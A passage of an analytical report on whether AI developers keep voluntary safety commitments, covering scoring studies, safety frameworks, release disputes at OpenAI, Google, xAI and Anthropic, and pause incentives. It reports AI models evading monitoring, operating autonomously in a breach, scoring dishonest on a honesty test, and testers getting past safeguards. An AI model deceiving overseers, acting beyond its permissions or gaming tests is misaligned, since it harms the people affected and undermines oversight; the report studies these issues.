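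An AI company could have the same motive. If it tests every model but has never promised to, it can skip a test next year without breaking its word. Its published commitments would then understate how much it tests now, but it might test less under pressure.

### What markets ask of AI developers

The closest equivalent to ISO 14001 for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. To be certified, a company has to assess the risks of its AI systems, assign responsibilities, keep records and review how its management system is working. The standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Amazon's cloud business announced its certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. Their corporate customers could then add the certificates to their procurement files.

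Buyers also write their own terms. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to bar AI suppliers from training publicly available models on non-public government data without permission. Terms like this protect the buyer. A bank that licenses a chatbot has good reason to check that it won't leak customer records, but the bank bears only a tiny share of the harm if the same model helps a stranger make a biological weapon. If AI developers behave like the chemical companies, customers' demands will improve reliability and privacy more than they reduce catastrophic risk.

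In principle, insurers have a stronger reason than ordinary certifiers to look closely, because they pay when something goes wrong. AIUC, the startup behind the audit framework that American executives helped to shape, also insures AI agents. But insurers can also protect themselves by excluding AI from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If a developer's policy excludes those claims, testing its models more carefully won't lower its premium. Insurers also cap payouts, so they have little stake in the very largest disasters even when a policy covers AI.

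Investors mostly ask for disclosure. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its main risks, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus did so in stark terms. Securities law punishes a company for misleading investors about a risk but doesn't require the company to reduce it. Disclosing a risk may even protect the company from lawsuits if the harm occurs.

It will be hard to test whether any of these demands changes what developers do. King and Lenox had ten years of emissions figures from both members and non-members. ISO/IEC 42001 is three years old, and AI developers don't have to publish any comparable yearly measure of the harm or danger their models cause. The certified firms in China that Christmann and Taylor studied are probably the closest parallel. That study suggests that a developer's effort will depend on whether customers ask for the test results as well as the certificate,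 and whether they would switch to another model if the results were bad.

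## How many of their voluntary commitments have AI companies carried out?

Researchers mostly have to rely on what AI companies publish about themselves to judge whether they keep their promises. By the end of 2024, the signatories of the 2023 White House commitments had published evidence of doing about half of what they promised. The record on the Seoul commitments is similar, with 12 known frameworks from 20 signatories. Researchers have given the contents of these frameworks low grades. It is harder to find out whether companies follow their frameworks, and few outsiders have checked.

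### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

- to red-team their models
- to share information about risks with governments and other companies
- to protect model weights
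- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to mark AI-generated audio and images
- to report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- to research risks to society
- to support work on large problems such as climate change and cancer

Wang and colleagues turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it gives access only to staff who need it.

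A company got a point if its own documents, made public by 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses didn't count. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so 76% is weaker agreement than it sounds. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments don't specify how much red-teaming is enough or what counts as protecting children.

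OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. The average was slightly above 50% in every version of the study. It was 54% in the abstract of the latest version, which appeared in conference proceedings in October 2025, 53.3% in that version's results section, and 52% and 53% in other abstracts. The individual scores listed in the latest version average 52.5%, so at least one of those scores is probably a misprint.

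| Signed | Members of the Frontier Model Forum | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67% | Inflection 37% |
| September 2023 | None | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% |
| July 2024 | None | Apple 13% |

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Forum, so the two comparisons are nearly the same. They differ only in where they place Inflection, which signed in July, wasn't a member, and scored below the September average. One company isn't enough to be sure, but its score suggests that signing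 early mattered less than being a large developer with staff to write and publish safety documents. Forum membership could also earn a point directly, because one of Wang and colleagues' indicators was belonging to a group that shares information on risks.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored higher because their business already fitted the commitments. The September group had slightly less time to publish evidence, but both groups had more than 15 months.

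### Which promises companies kept

All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they would want to tell customers anyway. All except Apple also listed inappropriate uses. Companies did much worse on promises that cost more or bring in no customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested their models for every kind of risk on the White House list. They were also the only two to get the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

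Companies scored an average of 17% for protecting model weights, and 11 of them scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two of the three points each, and only Anthropic described a programme for insider threats. The results section gives an average of 22.9%, but with 11 companies at zero and none above two points, the average can't exceed 20.8%.

The score for model weights is the hardest to interpret. A company may have good reasons to keep its defences secret from potential thieves, and only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets a zero, as does a company that leaves them unprotected. Some of the 11 companies also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect.

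Rewards for reporting flaws are a better test, because a bounty programme works only if outsiders know about it. A company with no public programme very probably has none. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average was 34%. Salesforce said publicly that its bounty programme helped it meet the commitment, but didn't say that the programme covered its AI systems, so Wang and colleagues gave it no point.

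Other scores are too generous. Eight of the companies made no audio or image models, so they could get all four points for marking AI-generated content without doing anything. A company that earned 11 of the 30 points, including these four, would fall from 37% to 27% if those indicators were left out. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms hides child sexual exploitation from detection. Because every indicator is yes or no, a modest red-teaming exercise can count as much as a thorough one.

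The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. All the companies in it had signed, so unlike the research on chemical companies, it has no non-signatories for comparison. Wang and colleagues did not measure what each company was doing before it signed. Their automated search looked for anything a company had done since the start of 2023, so a company could earn a point for something it did months before signing. If most signatories would have acted anyway, a high score may reflect which companies signed rather than any effect of signing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they have done about it and whether they would have done it anyway.

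Earlier, less systematic checks had similar results. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first companies signed, called adherence "patchy". Around the same time, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and public reporting. The White House never set up a way to monitor the commitments.

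### Twelve frameworks from 20 signatories

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because the promised frameworks were due by the AI summit in Paris, which opened on 10 February 2025. Some months earlier, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks, and another 13 companies had indicated that they would do so by February. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported on 7 February that four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, had joined the commitments just before the summit.

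METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks what the signatories have published.

| What the company published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A framework before 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver |
| A framework in February 2025, by the deadline | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon |
| A draft by the deadline and a finished framework in August 2025 | xAI |
| A framework by March 2025 | Nvidia |
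| A related document | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

The deadline seems to have had some effect, since five companies published in the ten days before it, though they could have published at any time since the previous May. Magic had its framework before it signed, so signing can't have made it write one.

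Companies that missed the deadline had little reason to publish a framework later. METR counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025 and named the same 12 in December. In June 2026, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published one.

Nobody with authority over the companies pursued those that had published no framework. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, says the Paris summit's programme included no follow-up on the frameworks due that week. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, mentions a check after the deadline, but a civil society group carried it out. The Seoul commitments have no equivalent of the EU's infringement procedure.

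Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter AI safety practices, announced that ten of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave six companies an F and gave the highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic. The ten included Meta and xAI, although both had released a document by then. The Midas Project assessed whether each document contained what the company had promised, such as clear risk thresholds, and it found the thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. These grades are one group's judgement, but they show why a count of published frameworks can overstate how much of the commitment companies have carried out.

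### What the frameworks commit companies to

In December 2025 researchers published a more detailed assessment of the 12 frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries with long experience of dangerous technology, such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, measures and reduces risks, and how it governs this process.

Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Many of the elements the researchers looked for were missing or only loosely described. METR's counts of what the frameworks contain look better because METR recorded only whether an element was present.

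The researchers acknowledged that low scores may be natural in a field this young. Airlines and nuclear plants have had decades to work out their procedures, and a framework that scored 100% might demand measurements that nobody yet knows how to make. But the researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks on each criterion. So the typical company could do far better just by copying its competitors. The remaining 46% would require practices that no company had put in its framework.

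Discretionary wording makes compliance harder to check than missing content does. The researchers found the commitments so vague that a reader often can't predict what a company would decide, judge whether its planned response would be adequate, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. If a framework provides only that the company "may" delay a release after an alarming test result, the company complies whether or not it delays.

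The researchers scored only the documents, so a company with a low score may still do careful work. It might write a short, cautious framework on its lawyers' advice but test its models thoroughly.

### Grades from a panel of experts

The broadest assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. Most of the evidence came from public documents, benchmark results and news reports. The institute also sent each company a questionnaire, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

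Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who studies international AI governance at Oxford. Each reviewer graded only the areas that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to numbers, with an A worth 4.0, averaged them within each area, and then averaged the six area scores.

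| Company | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Status under the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | Published, "substantially implemented" |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | Published, implementation in progress |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | Published, implementation in progress |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | Published, "substantially implemented" |
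| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | Signed, not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | Not signed |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | Published, implementation in progress |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | Not signed |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | Signed, not published |

No company did better than a C+. (The institute's scorecard lists OpenAI's grade as a C, but its text lists the same score as a C+.) For their safety frameworks, Z.ai and Mistral, the two companies that had signed the Seoul commitments but published nothing, got a D- and an F. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which never signed, got the same two grades. The companies that signed without publishing therefore did no better than those that didn't sign, though four companies are too few to prove anything.

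The reviewers' comments on the frameworks resemble the December 2025 findings. Thresholds are rarely numerical, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can override its own Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without top executives' agreement. xAI's framework doesn't define who decides. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause.

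The grades for risk assessment come closer to measuring practice, because the institute told reviewers to look at tests that companies had carried out and to disregard promises. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had let independent experts review its safety evaluations. Some of the outsiders who tested models before release were paid by the developer. But these findings concern what the reviewers consider good practice, which may differ from what a company promised, so a company that promised little can keep its word and still get a poor grade.

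The index has other limits, several of which the institute acknowledges. The institute can't verify what companies report, so it has to assume that official statements are true. It often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. The index doesn't grade the protection of model weights, because companies disclose so little about it. Reviewers' backgrounds also affect their judgement, as they would on any panel.

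The overall grade also covers matters other than safety commitments, including military contracts, user privacy and the company's stance on regulation. Companies can also be marked on whether they answered the institute's questionnaire and whether they endorsed a 2025 statement, backed by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could reasonably refuse to sign that statement and still keep every promise it has made. The grades for particular areas are therefore more useful than the overall grade for judging whether companies keep their commitments.

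### Having a framework, writing a good one and following it

These measures are easy to confuse because they all score companies, but they assess different things. METR's count records whether a company has a framework, and the scoring against 65 criteria rates the framework's quality, but neither measures whether the company follows it. Wang and colleagues come closer because they assessed whether companies had taken particular actions, though they had to rely on the companies' own accounts, and their evidence predates most of the frameworks. The *AI Safety Index* combines all three kinds of assessment.

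A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. xAI has published a framework, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team. Alibaba Cloud has no published framework, but reviewers gave it some credit for having a dedicated safety team. In this respect, Alibaba Cloud is similar to the police agencies that practised community policing without a written policy.

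Researchers have done the least work on measuring whether companies follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, states that external assessments of compliance "so far remain limited" because most frameworks are recent, companies publish little information, and there are no standardised external audits. It also cites a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, and infers that adherence to frameworks is likely to vary between companies and between kinds of risk. That inference is reasonable but indirect, because the earlier commitments involved different promises and many different companies.

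For now, some of the most direct evidence comes from the companies themselves. The entry "substantially implemented" in Anthropic's row of the table comes from the company's answer to the institute's questionnaire, and means that most of the policies, processes and safeguards in the framework are fully in operation. The answer doesn't identify the rest, which could be anything from minor paperwork to the most important safeguards.

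Such answers still have some value, because companies sometimes admit to things that make them look bad. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, and that outsiders had finished testing its model only after it had been widely used inside the company. A company that only wanted to look good would probably have left these questions blank, but outsiders cannot know what the companies left out.

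The Seoul signatories had promised to tell the public more than this. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to be publicly transparent about how it was implementing the commitments. The text makes an exception for information that would increase risks or reveal sensitive commercial details. That could justify not disclosing how a company protects its model weights, but it is a poor excuse for not disclosing whether a promised test took place.

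## What happens when a safety commitment stands in the way of a release?

A safety framework places little burden on a company until it has a model ready to release and the framework requires more work first. Between August 2025 and February 2026, critics accused four developers of releasing models without that work or of dropping the requirement. OpenAI read its promise narrowly, Google relied on an earlier evaluation, and xAI said its own limit did not apply. Anthropic rewrote its promise and wrote a second, less substantial document for regulators.

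Several of the charges come from the Midas Project, a campaigning watchdog with a reason to look for breaches and describe them harshly. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the group's case against all four companies and includes some of their replies.

### OpenAI and the safeguards it said were not due

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A table lists the harm such a model could do and the safeguards it needs, including protection against misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or disabling their monitoring. OpenAI must have this protection in place for "large-scale internal deployment", and the safeguards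 column lists no other condition.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a new coding model. This was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and the introduction said OpenAI was "activating the associated safeguards". Much later in the report, OpenAI acknowledged that it monitored internal use only after the fact, which wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against misalignment. It also said it had "recently realized" that the framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long attack without human direction.

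The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI, which had no robust test for long-range autonomy, replied that the model had shown none in proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed.

OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear in the table, but in the column that describes the harm. If the harm requires autonomy, one can argue that a model without autonomy doesn't need the safeguard.

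Two other passages favour the critics. A separate table calls for a misalignment report when a model has long-range autonomy and is High in any category, so the cybersecurity entry would add little if it carried the same condition. The framework also lists a lack of autonomy among the arguments that a safeguards report may use. OpenAI could have written the report and argued in it that the model was too limited to do serious harm by itself, but it treated those limits as a reason the report wasn't needed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post by the watchdog AI Lab Watch, had also said, ten months before the dispute, that the framework probably required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

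The evidence on the model's autonomy is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making discoveries after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of multi-stage attacks.

This is a real dispute about meaning, but the critics have the better reading. If they are right, this is a case of policy-practice decoupling. Drafts and messages from early 2025 could show what OpenAI meant when it wrote the table, and records from its Safety Advisory Group could show whether anyone raised the requirement before the launch. A better autonomy test would only establish whether OpenAI had met its own narrower reading of the promise. As Gallagher points out, no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model ships.

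The question arose again in July with the Hugging Face breach, in which two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that OpenAI could no longer defend itself by saying its models lacked autonomy, and asked "where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…*). In August, OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

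### Google and an evaluation of the previous model

Gallagher writes that Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 models. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

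The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations for its update to Deep Think. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had carried out "additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model, and that people had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

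The inference is plausible, but the higher score doesn't prove that Google had changed the underlying model. A model can do much better on reasoning tests if its developer gives it more computing time for each question. Either way, the higher score is a material increase in performance on any ordinary reading, so Google seems to have owed a new evaluation.

Google may have carried out its commitment. If it finished its additional tests before 12 February and they covered the risks in its framework, it kept its promise to evaluate, and its only failure was telling the public little about it. If the tests came later or covered something else, this was decoupling. Settling the question would require the dates and contents of those tests and a record of which model answered users' questions that week, all of which Google holds.

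### xAI and a limit for other models

xAI's framework of August 2025 contained something rare, a number that anyone could check. In Gallagher's account, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time. The Information, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* (2025), also found a violation in the company's own documents, and credited AI Lab Watch with noticing it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, accused xAI of "trying to do so quietly".

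xAI's answer was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit didn't apply. There is something to this, because people rarely ask a coding tool the kind of question on which a chatbot might mislead them. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's computer than in one that only talks. More importantly, xAI had published the limit only a week earlier, when it must have known that a coding model was nearly ready, and could have written an exemption then.

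Of the five cases, this one looks most like plain policy-practice decoupling. That verdict could change, mainly if the wording of the August framework limited the rule to general-purpose models. An internal decision made before the release, with reasons, would at least show that xAI had considered the rule.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison with the limit makes sense only if it measures dishonesty.) A score so close to the limit might be a coincidence, or xAI might have adjusted the model until it passed. Outsiders could investigate by testing the model on similar questions that xAI had never seen. Even an honest pass wouldn't be very reassuring, since the limit allows a model to lie almost half the time.

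### Anthropic gives up the pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic's promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, traces how it widened. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, extended the exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

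Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February and dropped the language that implied a pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own commitments include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". These now include security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model. Anthropic also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which "are not hard commitments".

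Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required defences in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or cutting back so far that it would amount to a pause. As a result, staff felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but he expected the pressure to grow.

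Karnofsky also argued that the evidence for a pause would probably be too weak to persuade anyone else. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that its model's biological and chemical risks were low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that they were high. He thought that a company that paused in this "grey zone" would seem to be raising a false alarm.

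In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another called the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" on which people had based career decisions. Karnofsky replied that he had expected major changes from the start and had seen few specifics about who had promised what. He accepted, though, that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that the commitment was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) also objected that Anthropic had abandoned earlier commitments.

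Williams and Freund first reacted negatively, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the change more closely. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't keep. They valued the new reports, but noted that Anthropic would still set its own goals and judge its own progress. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new transparency.

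This is backsliding rather than policy-practice decoupling, because Anthropic weakened the promise before it had to keep it. According to the new policy, the situation it was written for, in which Anthropic would pause while less careful rivals continued, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic also explained the change publicly, as the Seoul commitments require.

Later events will help show whether the revision was honest. If Karnofsky is right about the old incentives, Anthropic should now be quicker to admit that a model has crossed a threshold, because doing so no longer commits it to a pause. If internal forecasts from early 2026 showed that Anthropic expected the old policy to require a pause within months, it would be harder to believe that it changed the policy mainly to improve its design. Outsiders will have to judge a policy that keeps changing, since Anthropic had issued four more versions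 by 8 July.

A commenter in the discussion argued that a company that can change its promise whenever it likes hasn't committed to anything, an objection that applies to every voluntary framework. This is too strong if the embarrassment of changing a promise is enough to make a company hesitate. Anthropic did face heavy criticism for changing its promise, but the embarrassment didn't stop it from doing so.

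### A second document for regulators

Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards. Nobody could therefore enforce Anthropic's detailed commitments, only the framework's modest ones. Gallagher expects that an auditor checking compliance with the framework would probably find nothing wrong.

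A more innocent reason to keep two documents is that a company might reasonably not want to rewrite its main policy every time a legislature chose a different number. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence, while SB 53 sets much lower legal thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the legal thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

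But a different definition of risk doesn't explain why the legal document should contain weaker promises. Legal caution is a likelier reason, because a company can face penalties for missing an ambitious promise in a legally binding document. Unlike the police agencies that avoided a written policy, Anthropic did write down its more ambitious promises, but it kept them out of the legally binding document.

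Anthropic may follow both documents, so having two isn't decoupling in itself. The test would be a case where the voluntary policy required something burdensome and the legal one didn't. If Anthropic did it, the difference between them would matter little.

### Releases that companies held back

Companies have also restricted or delayed models in line with their own rules. Karnofsky credits the old Responsible Scaling Policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers developed new filters largely because of pressure from the policy. Other teams had to build the filters into the products, keep them cheap, handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests, and get partner companies to use them. He thinks that without the policy, some of these teams would have had other priorities and the protection would have been weak.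 He was working on the policy at the time, so he isn't neutral, but his account is more believable because he also doubts whether the result was worth all the effort.

OpenAI couldn't confirm that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level in cybersecurity, but applied its safeguards against misuse as a precaution. It diverted some risky requests to a weaker model and required people who often used the most sensitive functions to verify their identity. Hired testers found six ways to get past one of these safeguards consistently, and the UK's AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours. OpenAI didn't delay the release, but relied on its other layers of protection and promised to fix the gaps. The company carried out this part of its policy, but it is less clear how much protection the policy gave.

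In July 2026 OpenAI said it had cut off its own staff's access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had behaved in unwanted ways that the usual tests had missed. OpenAI wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access.

The longest delay involved a more powerful model, Astra. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It paused all internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August OpenAI had also stopped one type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run of that type was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20%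 as much computing power as the work it monitored.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later, and the model came out about a month after the first pause, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. OpenAI limited the released version's cybersecurity functions to defensive work and planned to open the more advanced ones in stages, according to *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開* (ITmedia NEWS, 2026).

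The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI let any work on Astra continue if it met the new rules. The framework didn't define adequate safeguards for a Critical model, so OpenAI decided during those weeks what would be enough. The promised halt therefore lasts only until OpenAI writes a standard it is willing to accept.

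Some critics think the halt came too late. Several experts told Nolan in July that the two models behind the Hugging Face breach already seemed to be Critical. OpenAI didn't answer the question of whether they were. It had already rated the one it released as High, and it repeated that rating in August. The definition of Critical is open to interpretation. It covers a model that can find exploitable flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, and Johnston conceded that the flaws used in the breach might not be severe enough.

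It is also hard to tell how much the framework contributed to the delay. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the Astra test results and the breach, and a company whose models have just attacked another firm has good reason to tighten its security even without a framework. But the framework gave OpenAI a threshold to announce, and releasing Astra immediately after saying it might be Critical would have been embarrassing.

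### Can one company afford to stop?

Anthropic defended its rewrite by arguing that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because less careful rivals would set the pace and the company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher notes that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power, who fund training runs that cost billions of dollars, won't accept commitments that reduce their returns.

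An invented example shows how the argument works. Two companies each have a risky model ready to release. A company that pauses alone loses 4, mostly in customers, and its rival gains 3. If both pause, each loses 1 from the delay. Each pause also makes a disaster less likely, which is worth 2 to each company. The table gives one company's total.

| | Rival releases | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Company releases | 0 | 5 |
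| Company pauses | −2 | 3 |

Both companies would rather pause together than release together, but each does better by releasing, whatever the other does. A company that has promised to pause will keep its word only if the penalty for breaking it is greater than 2, for example in fines, lost trust or staff who resign. If the pause were so long that a company pausing alone lost 20 rather than 4, the penalty would have to be greater than 18.

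This fits the record fairly well. OpenAI accepted delays of weeks, while Anthropic removed a promise that might have stopped it for years. Anthropic wasn't the only company to retreat from a pledge to pause, and reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* accused the companies that did of "moving the goalposts", Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

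A company can instead make its promise conditional on what its rivals do. In the example, both companies do best by pausing if each promises to pause whenever the other does and each can see what the other is doing. Anthropic now has commitments of this kind, which apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Such confidence is hard to get when companies train their models in private. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, allows it to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

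These clauses would make competitive pressure visible, because a company would have to name it as the reason for doing less. OpenAI argued about wording in February instead of invoking its clause, and Anthropic rewrote its policy instead of using its exception. xAI and Google gave reasons unrelated to competitors. Competition may still have influenced all four, but only Anthropic cited it publicly.

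Critics also reply that Anthropic hasn't fully acted on its own argument. If no company can reasonably stop alone, Williams and Freund write, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation that binds everyone, and its efforts seem to fall short. A commenter on Karnofsky's post similarly argued that leading developers help to create the political will they complain is missing. Another commenter answered that the new policy was itself an attempt to create it, by publishing the risks and spelling out what the whole industry would need to do.

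In its policy, Anthropic gives a "collective action problem" as the reason for the change, but Karnofsky doesn't regard the race to build powerful AI as a coordination problem. He thinks the old commitments were badly designed, and that nobody yet knows enough to write rigid rules for models that don't exist. On that view, keeping the old text would have been unwise even with an agreement among all the developers. The two explanations call for different remedies. A law that bound every company would remove the competitive disadvantage, but someone would still need to write rules that made sense when the models arrived.

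## Does putting AI commitments into law change what companies do?

Since January 2026 California has been able to fine large AI developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, and since August the European Commission has been able to fine them for breaking the EU's AI Act. Both laws have led companies to write more documents. There is much less evidence that either law has changed how companies test or contain their models. As far as is publicly known, no developer has paid a fine under either law.

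### Companies write the rules and the state enforces them

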